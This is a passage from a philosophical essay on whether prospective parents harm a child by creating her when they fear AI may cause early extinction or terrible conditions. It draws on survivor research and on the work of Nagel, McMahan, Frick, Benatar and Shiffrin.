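Sick people usually have someone trying to help them, but survivors of camps, slavery and long captivity lived under the control of people who were indifferent or cruel. Their testimony is therefore closer to what some parents fear from AI. In *Unraveling the Mystery of Health* (1987), the sociologist Aaron Antonovsky recalled a study of middle-aged women in Israel. Of those who had survived Nazi concentration camps, 29 percent were in fairly good emotional health, compared with 51 percent of the other women. The camps had done lasting damage, but Antonovsky was struck that so many of the survivors were well at all.

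In *Surviving the Holocaust* (2010), Efrat Barel and colleagues pooled results from 71 samples of survivors and comparison groups. The survivors had many more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, but on average their physical health and mental abilities were about as good as those of other people their age. Such research measures health and symptoms, usually decades later. It doesn't show how survivors would have judged their lives as a whole, since a person can have nightmares for fifty years and still think her life well worth having.

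It also leaves out the people who died. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) that survivors like him were not the true witnesses, because those who had experienced the worst had not come back. This selection problem is far more severe than the one in the locked-in survey.

The record of American slavery has other gaps. In the late 1930s, interviewers working for the US government recorded the memories of more than 2,000 people who had been born into slavery. Most had been children when slavery ended in 1865 and had since lived in legal freedom for about seventy years. Many were speaking to white interviewers in the segregated South, where frankness could be dangerous. If one of them was glad to have lived, we can infer little from that about what the same life would have been worth if slavery had never ended. Survivors' lives do show that terrible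 years need not make a whole life bad, provided they end early enough for something better to follow.

### A bad state, a bad life and the wish to go on

Most of this evidence concerns a state or a period, but a prospective parent needs to judge a whole life, which can be good despite some terrible years. A life can also be worse than the evidence suggests, since a person who is fairly content when a researcher calls may have had a long and miserable past, which still counts toward lifetime welfare.

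Wanting to go on living also doesn't prove that a life was worth starting. A prisoner may want to live because she loves her daughter, hopes to be free, fears dying or has promised to tell others what happened, but these are reasons to continue a life that has already begun. Asking people whether they are glad to have been born is a more direct test, though they can hardly answer without thinking of the people they love. If someone says yes after careful thought, that is still strong evidence in most cases that her life was worth starting, and an outsider who wants to overrule her needs a better reason than horror at her circumstances.

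It also matters whether a child has known better conditions. Bruno and colleagues suggested that some patients with locked-in syndrome remain unhappy because they cannot let go of the needs and values of their earlier lives. A child born now might have the same difficulty if she remembered ordinary years before conditions became terrible.

### What this means for the futures parents fear

Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener (2001) interviewed 83 very poor people in Calcutta, including slum residents and people living on the street. On average, the interviewees rated their lives as a whole slightly below neutral, but they were satisfied with many parts of them, including their families and friendships. People can be dissatisfied with a life that is still good for them on balance, so a rating below neutral does not show that a life is worse than none. Poverty this severe seems to leave many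 people with lives they have reason to value, though that does not mean it does them little harm.

Oppression varies more. Under a regime that controls work and public speech but leaves people their homes and friendships, most lives could well be better than none. A regime that also separates families and keeps people in constant fear removes much of what helped the people in these studies adapt. A child who lived that way from age twelve until death might have a life worse than none, but the evidence is too weak to say how often that would happen.

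Unrelenting torment is a much clearer case. It leaves no relief in which to enjoy anything else, and all the main theories of welfare count such years as bad. A long and happy life that included a short period of torment might still be better than no life, although philosophers who think the worst suffering outweighs any amount of happiness would deny even that. An ordinary childhood would not come close to making up for decades of torment.

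## Whether an early death is a reason not to create someone

Most parents can imagine few things worse than the death of their child. It seems natural to conclude that anyone who foresees such a death has a strong reason not to conceive the child in the first place. Yet if death is bad for the reason that most philosophers give, this doesn't follow, at least as far as the child's own interests are concerned. The argument has four steps:

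1. A short life that is happy until it ends is above the zero level.
2. Death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the good life that would have followed.
3. If the parents never create the child, the child does not get that further life either.
4. So the early death is no reason, for the child's sake, against creating the child.

The argument depends on comparing a short life with no life, rather than with a long one. If AI is going to kill everyone ten years after a girl is born, her parents cannot give her eighty years, so their choice is between giving her ten years and not having her.

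The conclusion covers only death itself, not any fear or pain that comes with it, and only the child's interests, not the parents'. It also leaves open whether a happy life is a reason to create someone. If it is, a short happy life presumably gives less reason than a long one.

### Epicurus, Nagel and the loss of a future

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) would have rejected the second step, because he thought that death is not bad for the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his reasoning. On his hedonist view, something that is not an experience can be bad for a person only by causing her bad experiences. Being dead is not an experience, and it causes none. Dying can still be bad for her, since she may be conscious and in pain while it happens.

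If Epicurus was right, an early death is even less of a reason not to create someone. But his view would also imply that an AI that killed everyone alive today, instantly and without warning, would harm none of them, which hardly anyone believes. The usual reply to Epicurus is that something can be bad for us by depriving us of good experiences. Someone who is unconscious during a joyful occasion feels nothing bad, but she is still worse off for missing it.

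The best-known version of this reply is the deprivation account in Nagel's *Death* (1970), which holds that death is bad for someone because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. Nagel imagined an intelligent man who is left with the mental condition of a contented infant after a brain injury. The man doesn't mind, and a custodian meets all his remaining wants. We still pity him, because we compare his condition with the life he could have been living. Nagel thought we should regard the dead in the same way.

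A loss also needs someone to suffer it. Nagel allowed that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for Beethoven or for the world, but he denied that it was a misfortune for the children who never existed. He thought that all of us are fortunate to have been born, and he made no exception for people who die young. He wasn't writing about whether to have children, but his view of death supports the second and third steps of the argument.

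### Dying at two, at ten and at twenty

The simplest way to apply the deprivation account is to count the good years lost. On that measure, as *When is death worst for you?* (2009) points out, the worst possible time to die is the moment you come into existence. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, finds this very hard to believe. He assumes that each of us begins to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, about 28 weeks after conception. The measure would then imply that a fetus that died at that point suffered a greater misfortune than a teenager who died. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan also objects to the Global Burden of Disease study's use of this measure to compare the harm that different illnesses do. He calculates that it would favor saving some very premature babies over a larger number of ten-year-olds, which he calls a terrible mistake.

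McMahan's alternative is the time-relative interest account. It builds on Parfit's view that we have reason to care about our own futures because our present and future selves are connected by such things as memories, beliefs, intentions and traits of character. These connections vary in strength, and a newborn has almost none to the adult she would have become, so the life she loses by dying is, for her, rather like somebody else's. McMahan therefore measures the misfortune of a death both by how much good life is lost and by how strongly the person who dies would have been connected to the self who would have enjoyed it.

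A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose each child would otherwise have lived to eighty, every good year counts +1, and the strength of connection is 0.1 at age two, 0.6 at ten and 0.9 at twenty. These connection strengths are invented.

| Age at death | Lifetime welfare | Misfortune of death for Epicurus | Misfortune counted in good years lost | Misfortune on McMahan's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
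| 2 | +2 | None | 78 | 78 × 0.1 = 7.8 |
| 10 | +10 | None | 70 | 70 × 0.6 = 42 |
| 20 | +20 | None | 60 | 60 × 0.9 = 54 |

McMahan's view that death is a much smaller misfortune for a baby than for a twenty-year-old doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but whether death is worse at ten or at twenty does. If the connection at ten were 0.8, the child's misfortune would be 56, slightly greater than the young adult's.

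Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, agrees that many people think an infant's death is less bad than a young adult's, but he rejects McMahan's explanation. One of his objections is that it implies a person's interests could conflict from one age to another. It might be in someone's interest at thirty to make sure she has a painful treatment at ninety, and in her interest at ninety to refuse it. McMahan replies that such conflicts are real and that acting on them can be rational. He cites Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who arranges to give away the estates he will inherit because he expects to be less idealistic by then.

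This dispute matters less to the decision to have a child than it may seem to, because it is about how much a child loses by dying, and on all these views she would also go without those years if she were never conceived. On McMahan's account, dying at the very start of life is hardly different, for the one who dies, from never existing. Dying at twenty is a far greater misfortune, but the person has had twenty years of life by then. The table shows that the worst death on McMahan's account comes at the end of the best of the three lives.

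### A happy child and a miserable old man

Suppose Anna has ten happy years and dies painlessly in her sleep, while Ben lives to eighty in steady misery. If each of Anna's years counts +1 and each of Ben's counts −1, her life totals +10 and his −80. Even if each of his years counts only −0.1, his total is still −8. A couple who had to create one of them and considered only the child's sake should choose Anna.

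On the deprivation account, though, Anna's death is worse than Ben's, because she loses seventy good years and he loses none. Anyone who decided which of them to create by asking whose death was less bad would create Ben. So the badness of a death is a poor guide to whether a life is worth starting, and people who treat a child's early death as an obvious reason against conception may be making this mistake.

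Ben's case is artificial, and the comparison doesn't show how often real lives are like his. Many people in conditions that outsiders dread report good lives, and few are miserable without interruption. Nagel also thought that experience itself has great positive value, so life can be worth living even when the particular bad things in it outweigh the particular good ones. On that view, Ben's misery has to be severe for his life not to be worth living, and the comparison supports creating Anna only if his misery is that severe.

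On McMahan's account, a newborn loses little by dying because she is barely connected to her future self. A newborn Ben would then also seem to have little at stake in the misery that awaits him at fifty. McMahan addresses this problem with a case he calls "Suffering Later". A fetus will die painlessly unless doctors treat it at once. If they do, it will have a few weeks of mild pleasure and some neutral years, then months of intense suffering before it dies. McMahan believes the doctors should not treat it, even though it has almost no present stake in what happens years later. The suffering matters because of how bad it will be for the person at the time. He thinks the reason against creating someone with that future would be just as strong.

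### Fatal illness with and without suffering

Couples who know they both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease often go to great lengths to avoid having an affected child, and this may look like strong evidence that an early death is a reason not to create someone. Each of their children has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. In the most common form, a baby develops normally for about six months, then gradually loses movement, sight and hearing, and usually dies before age five.

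But the life of a child with Tay-Sachs is hard as well as short, so we can't tell from the couples' choice which of the two they want to avoid. McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) contains an imaginary case that separates them. The "Incurable Patient" has a genetic condition that always kills by the age of twenty but causes no significant pain or disability before then. McMahan also supposes that the patient could not have existed without those genes, because the same embryo with normal genes would have grown into a different person.

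McMahan was asking what we compare a death with when we call it tragic. In this case there seems to be nothing to compare it with, since nobody with the condition has ever lived longer. McMahan still thinks the death is tragic, and as bad as that of a healthy twenty-year-old killed by a bus, because we can imagine a cure that came in time. But someone deciding whether to create a person with the condition has no cure to offer. The person can have twenty healthy years or never exist, and it is hard to see how not creating him would be a kindness to him.

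Many people would still feel uneasy about conceiving him on purpose, perhaps partly because his parents could have had a different child who would live longer. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan discusses a choice between creating a person who will die at sixty and creating someone else who will have an equally good life until eighty. He thinks there is some moral reason to create the longer-lived person. But creating the shorter-lived person instead is worse for neither of them, since the longer-lived person never exists and the shorter-lived one gets sixty good years.

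Carriers of Tay-Sachs can often have a longer-lived child in place of one who would die early, because their next child will probably be healthy. A couple who expect AI to kill everyone in fifteen years don't have this alternative, because every child they could have before then would die at the same time. They would have it only if the danger might pass while they could still have children.

### When nearly half of all children died

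Until recently, almost anyone who had a child ran a high risk of outliving it. "Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation" (2013), by Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, estimates from records of hunter-gatherers and historical populations that about 27 percent of infants died in their first year and about 47.5 percent of children died before puberty. Worldwide, around 4 percent of children now die before the age of fifteen.

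People on LessWrong often bring up this history. One member argued that if a 50 percent chance of dying in childhood made it wrong to have a child, then nobody should have had children before industrial times. Few people are willing to say that nearly all their ancestors were wrong to have children. Many of those childhood deaths also involved more pain than a sudden extinction would.

The comparison has limits. For most of history people had little reliable contraception, and many depended on their children for labor and for care in old age, so having children doesn't show that they judged the risk acceptable for the child's sake. More than half of the deaths also came in the first year of life, when death is a much smaller misfortune on McMahan's account. Roughly one child in five died after infancy but before puberty, which is the better comparison for a child who dies at ten and was still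 an enormous risk by today's standards.

Historical deaths also came one at a time. Another LessWrong member pointed out that a separate 50 percent chance of death for each child is different from a 50 percent chance that all of one's children die together. Parents of two children who face separate risks have a one in four chance of losing both, while parents whose children face a shared risk have a one in two chance. Each child's own chance of dying is the same either way. A parent might reasonably fear the shared risk more, but children facing separate risks may also fear having to mourn a sibling.

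### Knowing that a child will die at ten

In November 2025, a LessWrong member published an essay mourning the ordinary life he no longer expected because of AI. One commenter thought it was a valid choice to have a child you expect to die at ten or twenty. The commenter added that, in a sense, everyone now dies young compared with people in a better society who might live to a thousand.

A self-described antinatalist, someone who thinks it wrong to create any human life, objected that creating a life you expect to end early is worse still. Parents know that a child might die of cancer at ten, the antinatalist wrote, but nobody chooses to have a child knowing that it will. Parents in earlier centuries accepted a risk but assumed that their children would grow up and have families. The antinatalist imagined a child finding out that her parents had never expected her to learn to drive or have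 a first kiss, and thought she would feel someone had played a cruel joke on her.

The point about earlier parents is weaker than it sounds. If 47.5 percent of children died and the deaths were independent, a couple with four children had only about an 8 percent chance of seeing all four reach puberty. They could be nearly sure of losing at least one, though they didn't know which. If being certain that a particular child will die makes a moral difference, it is hard to see how that could be for the child's sake, since she lives the same ten years whether or not her parents foresaw her death.

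In reply to the antinatalist, one writer said they would still have wanted to be created even if their parents had known the child would die at ten. This is some evidence that a short life can seem worth having, though the writer lived past ten and may find it hard to ignore the later years. We can't learn much more by asking adults to look back. Broome says that, from his present point of view, dying as an infant would have been a great loss to him. McMahan answers that nobody who dies in infancy ever has that point of view. He adds that if such backward-looking interests counted morally, they would also count against using contraception, because people now alive can be glad that their parents didn't use it.

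Another reader asked what average the antinatalist meant by a life shorter than average. A child with cancer dies sooner than other children born on the same day, while in an extinction they all die together. This reader had different intuitions about the two cases.

A child with cancer may be ill for months, watch her friends make plans that leave her out, and know that her parents will be left without her. An extinction that comes without warning would spare her all this, which makes it easier to accept from her point of view, but she would lose the same number of good years. Nagel observed that if people normally lived a thousand years, a death at eighty would be a tragedy, and that as things are it may be "just a more widespread tragedy". Similarly, a girl who dies at ten loses just as much if her classmates die too.

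### Fear, unfinished plans, pain and grief

A child who knows that she may die young can be frightened for years before anything happens, and that fear is bad for her even if the danger isn't real. Suppose it takes away a fifth of the value of each of the last five years of a ten-year life. Her total falls from +10 to +9. Fear would have to be far worse than that, and last for most of her childhood, to bring her life below zero. Parents can limit the fear somewhat by deciding what a young child hears about AI and how they talk about it, though they can't keep a twelve-year-old from the news.

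Unfinished plans are a more serious problem for the argument. Desire theorists think a thwarted desire is bad in itself, whether or not the person ever notices. A ten-year-old may want to become a vet, and a twenty-year-old may be halfway through a degree and hoping to marry her partner. If death thwarts those desires, it both takes away good years and adds something bad to the life already lived, which not conceiving the person would have avoided.

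It is hard to say how much thwarted plans add to the case against creating someone who will die young. People who die at eighty also leave desires unfulfilled, and most ten-year-olds who want to be vets become something else. A desire theorist could reply that the wish to go on living is much stronger than any of these, and that thwarting it outweighs everything the child enjoyed. But this would imply that the more a child loved being alive, the worse it was to create her, which is very hard to accept. Thwarted plans seem to be a reason against creating someone who will die young, weak if she dies as a toddler and stronger if she dies as a young adult, but usually not strong enough to outweigh a happy life.

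The pain of dying also counts for the child's sake. Even Epicurus's argument allows for this, although Nagel remarked that he would not really object to dying if death did not follow. But everyone who is born will die, and a person who lives to eighty may die more slowly and painfully than a child would in a sudden catastrophe. If the pain of an ordinary death were enough to make a life not worth starting, nobody should have children. An early death therefore counts against creating someone only to the extent that it would be more painful than the death she would otherwise face. In a slow or violent extinction it might be much more painful, and then the suffering, rather than the shortness of the life, would be a reason not to create her.

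Parents' grief can last for the rest of their lives, and anyone is entitled to decide not to risk it. In a quick extinction, parents would probably die when their child did, so most of their grief would come beforehand. One person on LessWrong asked how they could look at their children without mourning them from the first day. Another expected that having a baby would bring out strong protective instincts and dreaded being helpless to act on them. These are good reasons for some people not to have a child. But they concern the parents' interests, not the child's, so a parent who would willingly bear the grief need not be deterred by them.

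### Whether the parents wrong the child

Some people feel that parents wrong a child by having her when they know she will die young, even if her years are happy. The simplest version of this complaint is that she could have lived longer if they had acted differently. This fails in almost every case, since a child conceived later would be a different child, which is known as the non-identity problem. Parfit (1984) answers "No one" to a woman who wondered who we would have been if our parents had married other people.

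Parfit (1976), in *Rights, interests, and possible people*, also considered the idea that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. He concluded that this idea is incomplete, because it can't explain what is wrong with choosing to create people whose lives go less well when different people with better lives could have been created instead. That criticism applies when parents could have a longer-lived child instead, but a couple who expect everyone to die at once have no such choice.

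An act can also wrong someone without making them worse off. James Woodward, a philosopher who replied to Parfit in 1986, imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The refusal saved the man's life, but the airline still wronged him. Perhaps parents likewise violate a child's right to grow up when they create her knowing that she won't.

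The cases aren't very similar, though. The airline treated the man with contempt, while parents may create a child who will die young out of love and do everything they can for her. If she has a right to grow up, the people who build the AI that kills her violate it, not her parents. Her parents would wrong her more clearly if they neglected her because they thought her future didn't matter, or needlessly frightened her about it.

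### Whether a child's happiness depends on humanity's future

One LessWrong member feared that the happiness of children who will die in an extinction would be false and meaningless. Someone replied that every life ends, and that this doesn't make every life meaningless. Samuel Scheffler gives a more careful version of the worry in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where he argues that people would become despondent if nobody came after them. He uses "afterlife" to mean that other people continue to exist after we die.

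Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our natural lives but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile and humanity is dying out, though nobody dies early. In either case, he argues, a cancer researcher whose cure might take decades would have little reason to continue the work. He suspects that activities with no such practical aim would also matter less to us, including art, scholarship and perhaps even ordinary pleasures. He concludes that the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival.

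Harry Frankfurt, in a commentary printed in the same book, thought that Scheffler had gone too far and that many things, including music and friendship, would keep their value. Susan Wolf, another commentator, suggested that people who knew the end was coming could still find it worthwhile to care for one another. Nobody can test these guesses directly. But even if Scheffler is right about adults, his reasons apply poorly to young children. A toddler wants to be held and fed, to play, and to have her parents nearby. None of that depends on people existing a century from now, and she doesn't know that they might not.

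By age ten, a child may hope that tigers won't die out or want to discover something that people will remember, but she spends most of her day on games, stories, friends and family. Scheffler discusses the scene in *Annie Hall* in which the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny partly because the danger is so remote, and it would be less funny if the end were ten years away. Even then, Alvy would lose more by missing his own adult life than by missing humanity's future, and he would have had no adult life at all if his parents had never conceived him.

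Scheffler's argument has more force once the child is twenty. A student choosing a career, or thinking about having children of her own, may find that many of her plans make little sense if nobody will be alive in fifteen years. Her last years could then be much less good than her childhood, though not necessarily bad.

Younger children are more likely to suffer indirectly, through the adults around them. If teachers stop caring about their work and parents become too despondent to enjoy their children, a four-year-old's life gets worse even though she has never heard of extinction. This could happen if people became sure of the date of extinction years in advance. People who fear AI now disagree about whether and when it will kill anyone, and most of them still go to work and look after their families.

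## Why expected misery is held to count more than expected happiness

Suppose a couple think AI could bring their child one of three futures: centuries of life in something like utopia, death at twelve after a happy childhood, or survival in terrible conditions. If happiness counts as much in favor of creating someone as misery counts against it, the chance of utopia might balance the chance of misery. Many people think it can't, because they accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that only the misery counts. This asymmetry is the main philosophical reason to give survival in terrible conditions more weight than the other two futures.

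### Two claims that people can accept separately

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, set out this view while defending utilitarianism, the theory that we should make people as happy as possible. Critics said the theory would oblige us to have as many happy children as we could. Narveson replied that utilitarian duties arise only when an action would change someone's happiness. Being born does not make a happy child happier, because she had no earlier condition to improve on. He imagined a king telling his people that the nation's happiness will soon rise because a city of very happy Martians is about to join it. None of the existing citizens would be happier, and Narveson thought that people who have a child to raise the general happiness make the same mistake as the king.

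Narveson treated misery differently because of what counts as breaking a duty. A couple who have no child can't have failed to prevent their child's suffering. But a couple who have a child knowing that she will inherit a painful lifelong disease have failed to prevent her suffering, which they could have avoided. Narveson later gave up utilitarianism but kept his view of what having children does for them. The view's well-known slogan is that morality requires us to make people happy, not to make happy people.

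McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, gave the asymmetry its name. It combines two claims:

- The claim about misery: if a person's life would be below the zero level, that is a strong moral reason not to create them.
- The claim about happiness: if a person's life would be above the zero level, that is no moral reason to create them, or at most a weak one.

Hardly anyone rejects the claim about misery. Frick (2014) points out in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* that most opponents of the asymmetry accept it and deny only the claim about happiness. Both claims concern reasons that come from the child's own welfare. A couple may have other reasons for wanting a child, including their own happiness, and the asymmetry does not make it wrong to have a happy child.

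The asymmetry can be applied to AI using the earlier totals of +12 for a happy life that ends at twelve and −28 for one that continues through forty bad years, along with +1,000 for a life of a thousand good years in utopia. Under the asymmetry, neither the short happy life nor the utopian one gives the parents a reason for or against creating the child, while the life that ends in misery gives them a strong reason against. The LessWrong contributor who called having a child a freeroll was counting utopia as a win. If the asymmetry is correct, utopia isn't a win as far as the child's sake is concerned, which leaves only the possible loss from a life that ends in misery.

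Frick describes milder versions of the view that would soften this result. In one, happiness gives a reason to create someone, but misery gives a much stronger reason not to. In another, happiness gives a reason only above some high level of lifetime welfare. A thousand years of utopia could well exceed that level even if an ordinary life does not, so someone who holds this version could count the hope of utopia in favor of having a child while treating twelve happy years as neutral.

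### Whether anyone could complain

One defense of the asymmetry starts from the idea that an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone who exists at some time. Parfit discussed this defense but didn't accept it. If a couple have a child whose life is wretched, their act is bad for that child, who can complain about it, but if they could have had a happy child and chose not to, nobody exists who could complain. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, similarly held that having the wretched child is wrong because an actual person is miserable.

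Narveson couldn't easily use this defense, because he also thought that being born neither benefits nor harms anyone. McMahan noticed that if birth cannot harm a child, it is hard to see what complaint the miserable child has. Parfit suggested that existing can be bad for someone without being worse than never existing. The miserable child would then have a complaint, but critics can reply that existing is good for the happy child in the same sense.

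Another difficulty is that the parents' decision determines who exists to complain. Frick imagines a choice between creating J, who would be miserable for 25 years, and K, who would be miserable for 50. If we create J, only J can complain, so it seems we should have created K, and vice versa if we create K. A defender can avoid this reversal by comparing the complaints that the two choices would produce and creating J, whose complaint would be smaller.

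A parent might also object that if AI made the child miserable, the complaint should be against whoever built it. The philosopher L. W. Sumner similarly proposed that conception deserves credit for only a fraction of the good or bad in a life, because many other things contribute to it. He compared conception to casting one of the hundred votes needed to win an election. McMahan replied that if all hundred votes are necessary, taking one away loses the whole election. In the same way, not conceiving a child would prevent all of her misery, so all of it counts as a reason against conceiving her. This doesn't settle who deserves the blame. The people who built the AI might deserve nearly all of it, and parents who had good grounds for hope might deserve none.

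### Reasons that depend on someone's existing

Most people think they should keep their promises, but not that they should make more promises in order to have more to keep. In 1967, Narveson compared this to having children, and Frick (2020) built a theory on the comparison in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*. He thinks our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existence, as our reasons to keep promises are conditional on our having made them.

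Frick argues for the claim about happiness in steps:

1. It matters that people are happy because people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because of properties that she has, such as being able to fare well or badly and to choose her own ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So when happiness is missing only because the person who would have enjoyed it never exists, nothing has gone wrong.
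5. If we had a reason to create her for the sake of that happiness, something would have gone wrong when we didn't. So we have no such reason.

Frick thinks utilitarians are wrong to value people as containers for happiness. On their view, creating a happy person is as good as making someone who already exists happier by the same amount. He points out that we don't treat other values this way. We want people to treat one another justly, but we don't create extra people so that there will be more just treatment.

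Frick explains the claim about misery by saying that we have a reason to make sure that *if* we create someone, her life is worth living. Parents can satisfy this condition by giving a child a good life or by having no child. If they can't give her a good life, only having no child satisfies it. Parents who expect a child to survive in terrible conditions are in this position, because love and money may do little to protect her from a hostile AI. The condition doesn't count against having a child whose life would be short but happy, provided such a life is worth living.

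Aaron (2022) argues that Frick's comparisons with promising and justice fail, and that helping people for their own sake does not commit us to Frick's conclusion. The forum post *Against Conditional Beneficence* treats his article as a widely admired defense of the asymmetry but argues that it conflates two distinctions about what our reasons are for. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticize his theory but find it more plausible than earlier ones.

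The fifth step seems the most doubtful. A person could agree that people matter more fundamentally than happiness and still want to create someone for the sake of the person she will be. On that view, the reason to create her is how good her life will be if she exists, even though nobody is deprived if she doesn't. Promising is a poor guide because keeping a promise mainly avoids letting someone down, while a happy life seems good in its own right.

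### Giving suffering extra weight

Some people simply think suffering matters more than happiness. Karl Popper once wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. Others developed this remark into negative utilitarianism, the theory that the outcome with less suffering is always better. As Mogensen explains, few philosophers now take the theory seriously, and Popper himself later rejected that reading of his remark. The usual objection comes from R. N. Smart, who pointed out that the theory seems to favor the painless death of everyone alive, since anyone who goes on living will suffer at least a little. The theory favors this only if the deaths reduce total suffering, including that of other animals.

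A more moderate view gives suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. Suppose a twelve-year childhood contains 14 units of good and 2 of bad, for a total of +12. Counting the bad double lowers the total to +10, counting it seven times lowers it to zero, and counting it ten times lowers it to −6. So a parent who gives suffering enough weight may conclude that a happy childhood is not worth starting, and must then conclude the same about any longer life with the same ratio of good to bad. With a lower weight, happiness is still a reason to create someone, which the claim about happiness denies.

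Giving misery extra weight therefore doesn't produce the asymmetry by itself. Frick makes a related point about the common belief that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. That belief might explain why misery counts more than happiness in general, but it can't explain why making an existing person happy seems so much more important than creating a happy person, since both are benefits.

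Some people give special weight only to the worst suffering, which they think no amount of happiness can outweigh. This view fits the fear of AI better, because it rules out a life of torment but not a childhood with some illness and disappointment. The difficulty is that if happiness can outweigh suffering just short of the worst, a tiny increase in severity would make an enormous difference to whether a life was worth starting.

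### Benatar's comparison of existing with never existing

Benatar's asymmetry is stronger because he applies it to the good and bad things within each life, while the procreation asymmetry applies to whole lives. In *Better Never to Have Been*, he compares a person's existence with her never existing:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
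| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, but that existing is no better when it comes to pleasure, because nobody is deprived of the pleasure if the person never exists. He compares someone who often falls ill but recovers quickly with someone who can't recover quickly but never falls ill. The ability to recover quickly is good for the first person, but the second loses nothing by lacking it. Benatar concludes that existing always has a disadvantage compared with never existing and never has an advantage, so coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks this view also explains why we accept the procreation asymmetry.

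On Benatar's view, anyone whose life contains any suffering was harmed by being created. That includes a happy child who dies at twelve, having had earaches and quarrels, and a person in utopia who has only ever stubbed a toe. The harm is greater the worse the life is, so a life of misery would be a much greater harm than a happy childhood. But someone who accepts his argument has a reason not to have children regardless of AI.

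Mogensen finds a flaw in the argument by imagining two lives, each with two periods. In the mild life, each period contains a little pleasure (+1) and no pain. Benatar says that such a life is no worse than never existing. In the mixed life, the first period is blissful (+5) and the second contains a little pain (−1). The mixed life seems better than the mild one. If so, it can't be worse than never existing either, but Benatar's conclusion requires that it is. To keep his conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever better for someone to accept some pain for the sake of greater happiness.

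Even some opponents of having children doubt his argument. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, defend antinatalism on other grounds but call the argument from asymmetry "incomprehensible".

### Shiffrin and harm without consent

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, made a different argument in "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999). She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighboring island but has no way to speak to them, so he flies over and drops gold cubes worth millions of dollars each. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if asked.

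Shiffrin thinks the donor wronged the islander. We may injure someone without consent to save him from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a burning car. But the donor injured the islander only to give him something extra. She thinks parents do much the same. A child who is never conceived isn't in danger, so creating her doesn't save her from anything. It gives her the good things in life but also imposes pain, loss and eventually death, and she can't consent beforehand.

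As Meijers explains, Shiffrin holds that there is always something wrong with creating a person, though other considerations may justify it, while Benatar thinks it is wrong outright. Her argument also has different implications for each of the futures people expect from AI. In a utopia, a child would receive great benefits and perhaps suffer minor harm. A short happy life would bring fewer benefits and an earlier death, though every child dies eventually. A child who survives in terrible conditions may suffer enormous harm, and the benefits may end in childhood.

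Critics reply that requiring consent protects people's control over their own lives, and before conception there is nobody whose control the parents could override. Shiffrin can answer that the child will have a will of her own by the time she suffers the harm. Shiffrin would find it harder to explain why it should count for so little that nearly everyone is glad to have been born. The islander can picture his life without the gold or the broken arm, but a person who asks whether she would have agreed to be born has no earlier life to compare with this one.

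### Why joy would count for nothing

If misery counts against creating someone because it would be bad for her, happiness should presumably count in favor because it would be good for her. This objection has persuaded many philosophers, including McMahan, who named the asymmetry. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013), he argues that creating a person with a good life benefits her, and that we have a moral reason to give people this benefit.

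The complaint defense has an answer, since someone who never exists can't complain about missing out. But the happy child could be grateful to her parents, and it isn't obvious why complaints should matter morally when gratitude doesn't. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, notes the objection that counting only complaints already relies on an asymmetry. A defender might reply that people can demand that we not wrong them but can't demand gifts. That is plausible when the gifts are small, but less so when we could easily save someone's life.

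Ordinary practice gives the asymmetry some support. Frick cites Broome's observation that when a safer road saves lives, the people saved will have children and grandchildren, whose combined happiness may be far greater than their own. If creating happy people counted as much as helping existing ones, this would transform how we value safe roads, yet planners leave the descendants out. McMahan's view leads to a similar problem, because he has to ask whether the reason to create happy people could ever outweigh the reason to save existing people.

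These considerations may support the view that we have a weak reason to create happy people, rather than none. If so, the prospect of utopia gives us some reason to have children, but expected misery still counts for more than an equal amount of expected happiness.

### Neutral lives are hard to rank

The claim about happiness suggests that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome showed that this is hard to fit into a consistent ranking. If having a child with wellbeing of +5 is exactly as good as having no child, and so is having the same child with wellbeing of +6, then the child's life is exactly as good at +5 as at +6, which is plainly false. Defenders usually answer that the options can't be fully ranked, so having a happy child is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to having none.

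Mogensen sets out what follows from this answer with cases like these, where the numbers are each person's lifetime welfare:

| Outcome | Existing person | Possible child |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 5 | Never exists |
| Child with a barely good life | 5 | 1 |
| Equal lives | 4 | 4 |

The outcome with equal lives is better than the one in the middle row, because it contains more welfare and spreads it evenly. The middle row is no worse than having no child, since it only adds a happy person. So the outcome with equal lives can't be worse than having no child either. Yet it leaves the existing person with one unit less welfare than having no child would, and the only other change is an addition that was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things.

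By the same reasoning, adding a miserable person at −1 and a happy person at +5 need not be worse than adding neither. The asymmetry therefore doesn't imply that humanity should die out just because some future people will be miserable, although some of its critics have claimed it does. This is little comfort to a parent thinking of one child, though, because the happiness of somebody else's child doesn't benefit hers.

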